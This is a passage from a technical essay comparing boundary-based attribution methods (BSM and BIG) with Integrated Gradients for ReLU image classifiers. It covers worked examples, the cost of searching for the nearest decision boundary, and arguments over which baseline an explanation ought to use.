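and the input (1, 1), where it equals 4. The nearest boundary point is (0, 0). (Inside the circle around the input that passes through the origin, x₁ + x₂ is greater than half of x₁² + x₂². The margin is therefore greater than 5.5x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂², which is never negative.) At the origin both slopes are 1. On the way to the input, the slope of x₂ falls from 1 to −2, with an average of −0.5, while the slope of x₁ averages 4.5. BIG is therefore (4.5, −0.5). A ReLU network can approximate this function as closely as one likes, so negative attributions are possible in ReLU networks too.

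When all the attributions are positive, they don't indicate which way a feature would have to change. Morasso and colleagues consider this a serious loss in medicine. Their example is a classifier that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A doctor needs to know whether a larger or a smaller volume points to the disease. They therefore recommend examining the average gradient and the difference from the baseline separately, before multiplying them. In the worked example, these are (1, −11/7) and (7/17, −28/17). The negative second components mean that raising x₂ lowers the margin on average and that the input's x₂ is lower than the boundary point's, neither of which can be read from their product, 44/17.

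### One logit or the margin

Wang and colleagues' definitions use the logit of the predicted class, f_c, whose gradient need not be parallel to the margin's gradient, so BSM as defined need not be perpendicular to any boundary. Wang and colleagues describe a boundary as the place where one logit overtakes another. But in the appendix, where they relate saliency maps to boundaries, they take the normal vector to be the gradient of the model's output at the boundary point. That is correct for a classifier with a single score whose sign decides the class, but generally not for one with a separate logit for each class.

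The worked example can be written as a network with two logits, 1 + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) for the first class and 4 ReLU(x₂ − 2) for the second. Their difference is the same margin as before, so the boundary and the nearest boundary point are unchanged. The gradient of the first logit at that point is (1, 0). As defined, BSM is therefore identical to the saliency map, and BIG is (7/17, 0). Both assign zero to x₂, the feature that matters most at the boundary.

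A network can also produce the same margin by setting the first logit to the whole expression and the second to zero. For this network, BSM as defined is (1, −4). The two networks output identical probabilities for every input because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, but a method that explains one logit can still give them different explanations.

Using the single logit can also give weight to features that don't separate the two classes. Suppose a linear model's logit for "cat" has weights (1, 1) and its logit for "fox" has weights (1, −1). The first feature, perhaps the presence of fur, affects both logits equally and so has no bearing on the choice between them. The boundary's normal vector is (0, 2), but BSM as defined is (1, 1), which gives fur half the total weight.

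BIG corrects this second error because the difference x − x′ points along the true normal vector, whichever output supplies the gradients, and here it is zero for fur. BIG doesn't correct the first error, because a feature that affects only the rival's logit has an average slope of zero in f_c. When the gradients come from a single logit, even a linear model can produce negative attributions. If a feature raises the predicted class's logit but raises the rival's more, its entry in the normal vector is negative while its slope in f_c is positive.

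Using the margin solves these problems and requires only knowing which class is on the other side of the boundary. DeepFool already uses the margin. At each step, for every rival class it considers, it computes the difference between the gradients of that class's logit and the predicted class's logit.

Using the predicted class's probability would also work for BSM if only two classes have substantial probability at the boundary point. The factor p(1 − p), which shrank the gradient almost to zero in the fireboat photograph, then reaches its maximum of 1/4, and the gradient of the probability is parallel to the normal vector. If other classes also have substantial probability, their margins contribute to the gradient and turn it away from the normal.

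### The saturated function

The saliency map of the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero at x = 2. We can apply the boundary methods by treating f as a margin. It is positive for x > 0 and negative for x < 0, so the nearest boundary point is x = 0.

The slope at 0 is 1, so BSM is 1. BIG uses 0 as its baseline, as IG did earlier, so it also gives an attribution of 1. That agreement depends on where the boundary is. If the classifier switched classes at f = 0.5, the margin would be f − 0.5 and the boundary would be at x = 0.5. BSM would still be 1, but BIG would be 0.5, which is the margin at the input.

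When the output is the margin, saturation can't reduce all of BIG's attributions to zero, because they add up to the margin at the input, which is positive for any class the network predicts without a tie. In a ReLU network, the margin's slope along the last segment of the line before the boundary can't be zero either, because the margin falls from a positive value to zero there. If BSM takes the gradient from that side, at least one of its entries is therefore nonzero. Neither argument applies when the output is a single logit, which may be just as high at the boundary as at the input if the prediction changes only because another class's logit rises.

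### What BIG averages

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains that BIG replaces IG's baseline with an adversarial example and accumulates gradients in the same way as IG. All the gradients therefore come from the straight line between that example and the input. Wang and colleagues describe BIG as "the aggregated normal vectors of all nearby boundaries", but it does not sample the decision boundary in every direction around the input.

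The line from the input to x′ meets a decision boundary only at x′, because by definition every point closer to the input has the original label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients elsewhere on the line are normal vectors of linear extensions of local boundaries, and that these extensions need not be real boundaries.

In the worked example, BIG averages two gradients. The gradient (1, −4) has a weight of 11/28 and is the normal vector of the nearest real segment. The gradient (1, 0) has a weight of 17/28 and is perpendicular to the line x₁ = −1, which isn't a decision boundary anywhere. More than half of the weight therefore comes from an extended boundary. This gradient is still useful because it shows that x₂ stops mattering below 2, and without it the attributions wouldn't add up to the margin. But it describes how the margin grows between the boundary and the input, not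 a second boundary.

Real boundaries in other directions have no effect on BIG, as long as they are farther away than x′. For example, subtracting 10 ReLU(−x₁) from the example's margin changes nothing where x₁ is positive. Where x₁ is negative and x₂ is below 2, the margin becomes 1 + 9x₁, which is zero at x₁ = −1/9. This creates a vertical boundary to the left of the input, about 2.11 away, compared with 1.70 for the nearest boundary. Lowering x₁ alone can now change the prediction, which was impossible before, but the saliency map, BSM and BIG at (2, 1) stay the same.

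## Finding the nearest boundary in a real network

In the worked example, finding the nearest boundary point meant comparing the boundary segments in four activation regions. An image classifier has far too many regions to compare them all, so BSM and BIG depend in practice on how well a search can approximate the nearest boundary point.

### Why an exact search is hard

Certifying robustness means proving that no change of length ε or less to an input alters the predicted class. Knowing the distance to the nearest boundary settles this for every ε, because the prediction is robust up to that distance and no further. Conversely, a program that can check robustness at any ε can be used to find the distance by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. For example, if the prediction is robust at 1 but not at 2, the next value to check is 1.5. If the program also produces an adversarial example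 each time robustness fails, these examples approach the nearest boundary. Wang and colleagues therefore treat certifying robustness and finding the nearest boundary as the same problem.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Finding the nearest boundary point is at least as hard (NP-hard), because its distance from the input would show whether such an example exists.

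The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. A well-known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

To check that all n clauses hold, add up their values and compute ReLU(sum − (n − 1)), which is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that a classifier changes its label only when this output reaches 1. Start from the input where every variable is 1/2, and allow each variable to move by up to 1/2. An adversarial example is then a solution to the 3SAT problem. (The network also needs a few units that lower the output when a variable is neither 0 nor 1.)

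This is a worst-case result. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that suit the proof and did not consider how likely training is to produce them, so a trained network may be easier to search. Even on trained networks, though, exact methods slow down quickly as the network grows.

### An exact search, region by region

GeoCert, the exact method of Jordan and colleagues, searches outward from the input through neighbouring activation regions. Each side of a region is either shared with another region or part of the decision boundary.

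1. Compute the distance from the input to every side of its own region, and put the sides in a queue with the closest first.
2. Take the closest side out of the queue.
3. If it is a boundary segment, stop. The closest point on it is the nearest boundary point.
4. If it is a wall, enter the region behind it, add that region's other sides to the queue, and go back to step 2.

The search can't miss a closer boundary point, because a straight line from the input to such a point would cross only walls that are even closer, and the search would already have crossed those.

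In the worked example, the input (2, 1) lies in a region with two walls and no boundary segment. The wall x₂ = 2 is 1 unit away and the wall x₁ = 0 is 2 units away. GeoCert goes through the closer wall and finds two more sides, a boundary segment about 1.70 units away and a stretch of wall about 2.24 units away. The boundary segment is now first in the queue, so the search ends at (27/17, 45/17) without entering either region on the left.

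GeoCert spends most of its computation on finding the distance to each side. The closest point on a side's hyperplane may lie outside the side itself, so GeoCert has to solve a small optimisation problem for each one. It saves time by first finding any adversarial example, which gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary and lets it ignore sides farther away.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. It took an average of 4.8 seconds per image for a network with 70 hidden units and 21.9 seconds for one with 40, so the number of units alone doesn't determine the running time. Another exact method, which uses a mixed-integer solver for the whole problem, took 4.0 and 5.8 seconds respectively. On another network, with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither method finished within five minutes.

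Fromherz and colleagues made the search faster by measuring the distance to the hyperplane containing each side instead of to the side itself. This takes one simple formula per side, which a graphics processor can evaluate in large batches. However, the search sometimes ends without an answer, and it checks for a boundary within a fixed distance instead of finding the nearest one. On a digit classifier with three layers of 20 units, the median time was 0.012 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for GeoCert. With nine such layers, the faster method exceeded the two-minute limit on 37 of 100 images.

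### How large a network exact methods can handle

Researchers have since tested verification tools on much larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs. The largest network was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. Research teams and companies proposed these networks as tests, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

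Tools in the competition check whether a property holds for a given set of inputs, such as all images within 1/255 of the original at every pixel. Finding the nearest boundary takes a series of such checks. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances, measured by the largest change to any pixel, for about 4,500 images and 18 networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. This took about 45,000 core-hours, roughly one per image-network pair, and the solver still failed to confirm the optimum for 12% of the handwritten digits and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. By comparison, ResNet-50, the network Wang and colleagues wanted to explain, has about 25 million parameters.

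### The approximate search behind BIG

Wang and colleagues instead run three standard adversarial searches and keep the closest adversarial example that any of them finds.

The first is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly takes a small step that raises the network's loss, and if a step lands outside a ball of fixed radius around the input, it moves the point back to the ball's surface. Wang and colleagues run it with a series of radii, from 0.14 to 1.1 for the standard ImageNet model and from 1 to 6 for the robust ones, with up to 100 steps each. The second, the Carlini–Wagner attack, minimises the length of the change plus a penalty that applies while the network still predicts the original class, without restricting the search to a fixed ball. The third, AutoPGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

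Any adversarial example puts an upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary, so further searching can only lower the estimate. The table gives the average straight-line distances for ResNet-50, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The brackets show the size and type of change used in adversarial training. ℓ2 limits the total length of the change, and ℓ∞ limits the change to each pixel.

| Images and model | PGD alone | All three searches | Success rate |
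|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ2, 3.0) | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 2.385 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 2.378 | 1.949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust (ℓ2, 0.5) | 1.288 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

These distances are tiny for the standard models. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, and shifting each one by 0.36/255 moves the input a distance of 0.55. A point this close to the image may or may not be a meaningful reference.

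The Carlini–Wagner attack accounts for all the improvement over PGD, and AutoPGD does not visibly change the averages. The largest gain was on the standard CIFAR-10 model, where the average fell from 0.412 to 0.120. PGD's smallest radius there was 0.2, and PGD tends to end at the edge of its ball because it maximizes loss rather than minimizing distance, which may explain part of the gap. On the standard ImageNet model, the second search barely improved on PGD. This could mean that PGD was already close to the nearest boundary or that both searches missed it.

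### How close the approximation comes

Measuring how far a search overshoots the nearest boundary requires an exact method, so the evidence comes from small networks. Jordan and colleagues found that GeoCert's distances for handwritten digits were on average 31.6% shorter than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Marro and Lombardi got much closer to the exact distance by pooling seven simple searches, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, with an average overestimate of about 4% for digits and 2% for CIFAR-10. Neither result transfers directly to ResNet-50, but the second supports Wang and colleagues' decision to combine several searches.

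An estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary may be good even if it comes from the wrong boundary. Marro and Lombardi point out that checking robustness requires only the distance. BSM and BIG also need the right point, because the direction from the input to that point affects the attribution.

The worked example shows how much this can matter. Subtract 10 ReLU(−x₁) from its margin, which creates the vertical boundary at x₁ = −1/9, and take the input (1.5, 1). The nearest boundary point is on the sloping segment, about 1.58 away. The vertical boundary is about 1.61 away, only 2% farther. The two points give very different attributions for the margin of 2.5:

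| Boundary point | Distance | BSM | BIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.12, 2.53) | 1.58 | (1, −4) | (0.38, 2.12) |
| (−0.11, 1) | 1.61 | (9, 0) | (2.5, 0) |

A search that overshoots by 2% could therefore assign the entire margin to x₁ when the true nearest point gives x₂ about 85% of it. This doesn't happen at every input, because many near-misses lie on the same segment as the nearest point or on one with a similar normal vector.

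### When the search fails

If PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoPGD all fail, the pipeline returns the last point that PGD reached. The network still gives that point the original label, and the point isn't guaranteed to lie on a boundary. At the success rates above, this affects 27.9% of images for the standard ImageNet model and 25.9% for the robust model trained with ℓ2 changes. Wang and colleagues evaluated their attributions on 1,500 ImageNet images. Unless they left out the failures, roughly 400 of the BIG maps for each of these models don't use a boundary point as the baseline, as the method requires.

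For such an image, BSM is the gradient at an arbitrary point that the network assigns to the same class, and BIG is ordinary IG with a slightly altered copy of the image as its baseline. If the output is the margin, BIG's attributions no longer add up to the full margin, because the predicted class still has the highest score at the baseline. The map may still look reasonable, since PGD has moved the image in a direction that raises the loss.

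Some failures are due more to the search settings than to the network. For the standard ImageNet model, PGD was limited to a distance of 1.1 from the image, and Wang and colleagues attribute the higher success rates of the robust models to their larger search radii. A larger radius would probably make some of the failed searches succeed, though at greater distances. A successful search can also stop well past the boundary. Bisecting the line between the input and the adversarial example would then locate a point where the label changes, using a few more evaluations of the network.

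### Computing the integral

After finding a baseline, BIG averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. ExactLine, the algorithm Sotoudeh and Thakur used to count the linear pieces along a line, computes this average exactly for ReLU networks.

ExactLine processes the network one layer at a time. A layer of weighted sums keeps a straight line straight, so it adds no breaks. At a ReLU layer, each unit's value changes at a constant rate along the line, and the algorithm solves for the point where that value crosses zero. If the value is q at the start and r at the end, the crossing is a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. Each crossing inside the line splits it, and the algorithm passes each piece through the next layer separately. This is much easier than mapping all the regions around an input, because a line has only one dimension.

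Exact IG then needs only one gradient per piece, as in the worked example, where the line for BIG had two pieces.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to check the usual approximation for three CIFAR-10 networks with a black baseline. As Sundararajan and colleagues advise, they added sample points until the attributions summed to nearly the right total. The attributions still had average relative errors of 25%, 24% and 45%. The total can be nearly right despite such errors because overestimates for some features can cancel underestimates for others.

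They also counted how many evenly spaced points would reduce the error to 5%. Taking the gradient at the start of each interval required an average of 137, 150 and 269 points for the three networks. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, required 92, 92 and 223. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points.

Wang and colleagues used the trapezoidal rule with 20 points for both IG and BIG. Their networks and images were different, so the CIFAR-10 figures don't give the error directly, but 20 points are probably too few for accurate IG from a black image. BIG's error is probably smaller because its line is much shorter. A uniform mid-grey ImageNet picture is 194 units from black, while the average boundary point for the standard model was 0.55 from its image. Some of BIG's advantage over IG could therefore come from a more accurate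 integral instead of a better baseline.

### Running costs

The boundary search makes BIG much slower than IG. With Wang and colleagues' settings for the standard ImageNet model, the three searches take up to about 1,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 20 for the integral.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, timed several methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a single RTX 3090 graphics card, using batches as large as its memory allowed. IG processed 6.76 images per second and BIG 0.37, so BIG was about 18 times slower. The ratio was almost the same on CIFAR-10. Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) processed 0.28 images per second. Zhu and colleagues' own method, MFABA, processed 51.6 by reusing the gradients from its search. At these speeds, explaining 1,500 images takes under four minutes with IG and more than an hour with BIG.

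## Should an attribution follow the nearest boundary?

The search that makes BIG so much slower than IG is worthwhile only if the nearest boundary point is a better reference than a black image. Wang and colleagues' argument that it is has three steps:

1. An explanation of a classification should explain the predicted class, not the score behind it.
2. In a linear classifier, only the normal vector of the decision boundary does this.
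3. In a ReLU network, whose boundary has many segments, the nearest segment takes over that role.

They state the claim about linear classifiers without hedging. They offer the extension to ReLU networks more tentatively, as "one intuitive way" to generalise the linear case, and do not prove that it is the right way.

### The class or the score

Wang and colleagues draw the distinction between class and score when they discuss how to evaluate attributions. Some tests check whether a method divides the network's score correctly among the features. Wang and colleagues chose tests of whether the network associates relevant features with the label, because that is what interests them in classification.

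But a label leaves out information that people often need. A classifier may label two patients "ill" when their predicted risks are 51% and 99%, and a doctor may want to know what accounts for the difference.

BIG depends on the score as well as the class. For the linear margin x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the input (1, 1), the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), and BIG is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the margin by 1 + x₁², which is always positive, leaves the boundary and every input's label unchanged. But BIG becomes (1.21, 0.79), which raises the share of x₁ from 50% to 60%, because BIG averages the margin's gradients between the boundary point and the input. BSM, computed from the margin, points in the same direction for both classifiers. BSM is therefore the better choice for explaining only the class, although Wang and colleagues recommend BIG.

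A better argument for starting at the boundary takes the score into account. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, consider a classifier whose output is positive when an object is present and negative when it is absent. They want each pixel's contribution relative to the "state of maximal uncertainty", the set of inputs where the output is zero. Relative to that state, the score measures how firmly the classifier chose the class, and an attribution of the whole score explains both the choice and how firmly it was made.

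IG from a black image has no such guarantee. In the worked example, IG from (0, 0) explains a rise in the margin from 1 to 3. The network assigns both points to the same class, so the explanation doesn't cover what separates that class from the other one.

The right reference also depends on what the user is asking. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the decision boundary is the natural reference for explaining why a classifier chose one class over another. With more than two classes, each rival has its own boundary, so "Why 5 rather than 9?" and "Why 5 rather than 4?" need different references. BIG uses the boundary with the closest rival, so on ImageNet it may explain why an image was classified as a dog rather than as some class the user never considered. A search aimed at a chosen class would fix this, but the boundary it found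 would no longer be the nearest overall.

### What the normal vector leaves out

A linear classifier has the same normal vector everywhere, so the vector contains no information about the particular input. Montavon and colleagues make this objection to gradients in general, arguing that a gradient doesn't show how prominent a feature is in the data being explained.

Consider a spam filter with the score

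2 × (uses of "lottery") + 1 × (exclamation marks) − 3,

which labels an email as spam if the score is positive. An email with seven exclamation marks and no mention of a lottery scores 4. The normal vector is (2, 1), so "lottery" has twice the weight of an exclamation mark. That is useful for someone who wants to know which edits would affect the label most, but it doesn't explain how this email came to score 4. IG from an empty email gives (0, 7), with all the credit going to the exclamation marks.

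BIG gives (3.2, 0.8), so 80% of the credit goes to "lottery", a word that doesn't occur in the email. Its baseline has −1.6 uses of "lottery" and 6.2 exclamation marks. If the search allows only counts of zero or more, the nearest boundary point is (0, 3) and BIG gives (0, 4), which is much more sensible. Limits on the feature values can therefore make the attribution depend on the input's own values again.

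Montavon and colleagues compared two attribution rules on handwritten digits. The w²-rule uses the nearest point where a unit's output is zero, which may require a pixel darker than black. The other rule keeps every pixel within its valid range. It looks for a zero on the line between the input and an image in which every pixel has whichever extreme value lowers the unit's output most. A pixel that already has that value stays the same along the line and receives no attribution. Both rules produced blurred heatmaps, but those from the range-limited rule were well aligned with the digits, while those from the w²-rule were not perfectly aligned.

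One argument for the normal vector is that absent features can matter. An email with one exclamation mark and no "lottery" scores −2, so it isn't spam. With an empty email as the baseline, IG gives "lottery" zero attribution, although using the word once would raise the score to the boundary. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. With yes-or-no features and a zero baseline, every feature with the value zero receives zero attribution.

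The consequences can be serious in medicine. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) discuss pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can appear as an absence of the normal pattern. A baseline of zeros matches the diseased values, so IG assigns almost no attribution to the region that shows the disease.

For a linear model with a zero baseline, IG gives each feature the attribution xᵢwᵢ. This formula compares the input with zero, so it is no more neutral than BIG's as an account of "what produced the score". The normal vector instead shows which changes would affect the class, and Wang and colleagues' claim that it is the only faithful explanation holds only when that is the question.

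Bach and colleagues also object to a rule for linear classifiers that gives every feature's attribution the same sign as the score, so that every feature supports the prediction. They call this unrealistic for many classification problems. Their alternative adds an equal share of the constant b to each feature's weighted value. For the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (9, −1) has a score of 18. Their alternative gives attributions of (24.5, −6.5), so x₂ counts against the prediction, while BIG gives (6.48, 11.52), so both features support it.

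Their alternative is also a boundary method, because it equals IG from the baseline (5/6, 5/8), which lies on the decision boundary. Every boundary point gives attributions that add up to the score, so completeness doesn't favour the nearest one. The linear case has no negative attributions because the baseline is the nearest boundary point, not merely because it is on the boundary.

### Reasons for choosing the nearest point

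Bach and colleagues had a technical reason to stay close to the input. They used only the gradient at the boundary point, which usually becomes less accurate with distance. This reason doesn't apply to BIG, because its averaging removes that error.

Montavon and colleagues want a reference that removes the object and leaves the rest of the picture alone, such as a photograph of a building in which only the building is blurred. They suggest the nearest zero of the output as one way to find such a reference. But the smallest change that reaches this zero, measured in straight-line distance, moves each pixel in proportion to the margin's slope with respect to that pixel. It removes the object only if the slopes are concentrated on the object's pixels.

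Wang and colleagues argue for integrating gradients along a line from the nearest decision boundary because that line stays close to the input. A line from a black image crosses many activation regions far from the input, where the gradients may have little to do with how the network classifies that input. This is a reasonable argument for starting from a nearby boundary point, but it doesn't show why that point should be the nearest one.

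### Units of measurement

Distance depends on the units of the features. If we record x₂ in the earlier margin x₁ + x₂ − 1 in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, the input (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) and the weight on x₂ becomes 0.1. The classifier's predictions stay the same.

| Units of x₂ | Input | BSM | BIG | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
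| Ten times smaller | (1, 10) | (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.01) | (1, 1) |

With the smaller units, a change in x₂ counts as ten times longer, so the shortest route to the boundary consists almost entirely of lowering x₁. The nearest boundary point moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.01, 9.90), which is (0.01, 0.99) in the original units. Changing the units can give x₁ any share of BIG between 0 and 100%.

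Changing the input units doesn't change IG from zero, because a straight line stays straight and zero remains zero. BIG would also stay the same if its baseline remained the same physical point, but changing the units can change which boundary point is nearest.

The BSM values describe the same effect in both rows, where raising x₂ by one original unit raises the margin by 1. They mislead only when someone ranks the features by the size of their slopes. An ordinary saliency map has the same weakness.

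This objection is serious for tabular data, where one column may hold ages and another incomes. A common remedy is to scale each feature by its spread in the data, but the attribution then depends on the chosen scale and on the dataset. Images are less vulnerable because all pixels measure brightness in the same units. The usual ImageNet preprocessing divides red, green and blue values by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, and these small differences would barely affect BIG.

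Even with common units, there is more than one way to measure distance. The next table uses the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 at the input (3, 4), where the score is 20.

| Measure of distance | Nearest boundary point | BIG |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | (0.6, 0.8) | (7.2, 12.8) |
| Largest change to any feature | (0.14, 1.14) | (8.57, 11.43) |
| Sum of the changes | (3, −1) | (0, 20) |

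BIG users don't have to choose a baseline, but they do have to choose how to measure distance. Researchers studying adversarial examples use the largest change to any feature, the sum of the changes, and straight-line distance. Minimising the largest change tends to move every feature by the same amount, while minimising the sum tends to move only the feature with the greatest weight. Wang and colleagues use straight-line distance, for which the shortest route is parallel to the gradient. This simplifies the geometry, but it isn't evidence that straight-line distance captures which inputs are similar to the network or its users.

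### Ties between boundary points

An input can be equally close to two boundary points. Suppose the margin is min(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 and the input is (1, 1). The network changes its prediction when either feature falls below 0.5, so the nearest boundary points are (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), both at a distance of 0.5.

Only x₁ changes on the line from (0.5, 1) to the input, so BIG from that point is (0.5, 0). From the other point it is (0, 0.5). The two features have the same value in the input, and swapping them never changes the margin, yet BIG assigns the entire attribution to one of them, depending on which point the search ends at.

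Wang and colleagues use the same minimum function to argue for symmetry. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), a path that raises the features one after the other gives all the credit to the feature raised last. They write that only the straight line gives each feature an attribution of 1, but the symmetric value is 1/2, because the output rises by 1 in total and completeness requires the attributions to add up to that rise.

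Even this answer depends on a convention. The straight line runs along the crease where x₁ = x₂, and the minimum has no gradient there. A ReLU network can compute the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, IG gives all the credit to x₁. If the network instead computes the minimum as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), IG gives all the credit to x₂.

BIG doesn't break the symmetry property as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it, because the two features have different values in its baseline, 0.5 and 1. The asymmetry arises earlier, when the search picks one of two equally good baselines.

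IG with a zero baseline isn't stable in this example either. It gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller feature, at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1). BIG switches in the same place and in the same direction, so the minimum function gives little reason to prefer one method to the other.

They differ for a smoother function, the margin (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²), which is positive inside the square where both features lie between −1 and 1. For a point inside the square, the nearest boundary is the nearest side.

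| Input | IG from (0, 0) | BIG |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49) | (−0.22, −0.21) | (0.57, 0) |
| (0.49, 0.50) | (−0.21, −0.22) | (0, 0.57) |

The two inputs are almost identical and have the same margin, and IG gives them almost identical attributions. These are negative because the margin is higher at the baseline. BIG moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂ because a different side of the square is nearest. The score has no crease near these inputs, so the jump in BIG's attributions comes entirely from selecting the nearest boundary.

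Bach and colleagues suggest averaging when several zeros of the output are equally close. At (1, 1) in the minimum example, that would give (0.25, 0.25), which restores the symmetry. But the attributions still jump, because at (1, 1.01) only one boundary point is nearest and they become (0.5, 0). A smooth version would have to include boundary points somewhat farther away and reduce their weight gradually with distance, which BIG doesn't do.

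Exact ties for the nearest boundary are rare in practice, but several boundaries may lie at similar distances because an image has thousands of dimensions and many possible rival classes.

### Changes that no one can see

For a normally trained image network, the nearest boundary point is a copy of the image with a change too small to notice. A camera would be very unlikely to produce that exact change. If the image is a photograph of a dog, an explanation based on this point compares it with what looks like the same photograph, not with a picture of another object.

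Geiger and colleagues argue that a medical baseline should be a plausible medical image, be close to the input, and give an output for the disease that is close to neutral. The nearest boundary point is closer to the input than any other point with a different label, and its margin is zero. But it fails the plausibility requirement because the change from the input doesn't turn a diseased organ into a healthy one.

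Defenders of the boundary can answer that the network does react to the change. If a faint pattern alters the label, the label depends on that pattern, even if this seems odd to a person. An explanation limited to realistic changes could hide the dependence. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, describes a similar dispute about Shapley values, in which some researchers want explanations to be "true to the model" and others "true to the data". Following the nearest boundary clearly fits the first aim.

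That answer is convincing as an explanation of how the network could be fooled, but weaker as an explanation of why it usually tells dogs from cats. The slopes at an adversarial point show which pixels matter for one tiny, carefully aimed change, and ordinary photographs of cats don't differ from a photograph of a dog in that way. A pixel could therefore rank high in BIG without mattering when the network classifies ordinary photographs.

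Experiments can test whether the two rankings agree, for example by checking whether visible edits to the highlighted parts change the label. Wang and colleagues did this for one photograph of a black dog and a white dog, labelled "Labrador retriever". BIG gave more weight to the black dog. Removing the black dog changed the label to "English foxhound", while removing the white dog left it unchanged. This result supports BIG, but one photograph isn't enough to establish a pattern.

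A related objection, from Hentschel, is that the line from an artificial baseline to the input may pass through inputs unlike any the model has seen, where the model's gradients are unreliable. This affects a black baseline more than BIG's, because the line from black passes through very dark versions of the photograph, while every point on BIG's line looks like the original.

### Neutral predictions

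Other researchers still use a reference with a meaningful prediction but do not require it to be the nearest such point. Anh (2025) argues that choosing a baseline is difficult because IG comes from economics, which has a truly neutral starting point that AI lacks.

Izzo and colleagues define neutrality by how people use the model. If a bank refuses a loan whenever the predicted risk of default exceeds 50%, the neutral value is 50% because that prediction favours neither decision. The inputs with this prediction form the decision boundary. Izzo and colleagues choose a point on it using the distribution of each feature in the data instead of distance.

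For a single layer, the procedure uses one fraction p between 0 and 1 to set every feature. Each feature with a positive weight gets the value that a fraction p of the data falls below, and each feature with a negative weight gets the value that a fraction 1 − p falls below. At p = 0 every feature takes its least favourable value, and at p = 1 its most favourable. The output rises continuously as p increases, so some p gives exactly the neutral value.

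This choice doesn't depend on units. If x₁ and x₂ in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the neutral baseline is (0.5, 0.5). If x₂ is then measured in units one-tenth the size, the baseline becomes (0.5, 5), which is the same physical point, and both features still receive an attribution of 0.5. The baseline is also the same for every input, so it doesn't jump when an input moves slightly.

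Neutral values are harder to find in deeper networks. Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a single-layer network and work backwards from the output to find a neutral value for every unit. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, so the method is infeasible for large image classifiers.

The tests of the neutral baseline used Shapley values, a cost-sharing method that averages over every order in which the features could change. The data were 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features each, and a dataset of credit-card clients with 23 features. One test replaced the most important features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much its performance fell. On the synthetic data, averaging over baselines drawn from the data did best, followed by the zero baseline and the neutral one. On a reduced sample of the credit-card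 data, the neutral baseline did best. It was also the only baseline for which the network's confidence fell steadily to zero as features were removed. The final value of zero follows partly from how the baseline is defined, because an input made up entirely of neutral baseline values sits on the decision boundary.

Hentschel prefers the model's average prediction as the neutral reference. For a classifier, this is the list of average class probabilities. An attribution then explains why the model made its prediction for a particular case rather than the one it would make without knowing anything about the case. Hentschel considers the questions answered by using the decision boundary as the reference legitimate too, but thinks they bring in extra information about which alternative matters.

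The average prediction and the decision threshold can be far apart. Suppose a model predicts a rare disease with an average probability of 1% and gives one patient a probability of 30%. Comparing with the average explains why this patient's risk is so high, while comparing with a 50% decision threshold explains why the patient was still labelled healthy. If the two classes are equally common and the average probability is 50%, the neutral inputs are exactly those on the decision boundary. With ten equally common digits, the neutral inputs are those where all ten logits are equal, so an image halfway between a 3 and an 8 isn't neutral if the network gives the other digits almost no probability.

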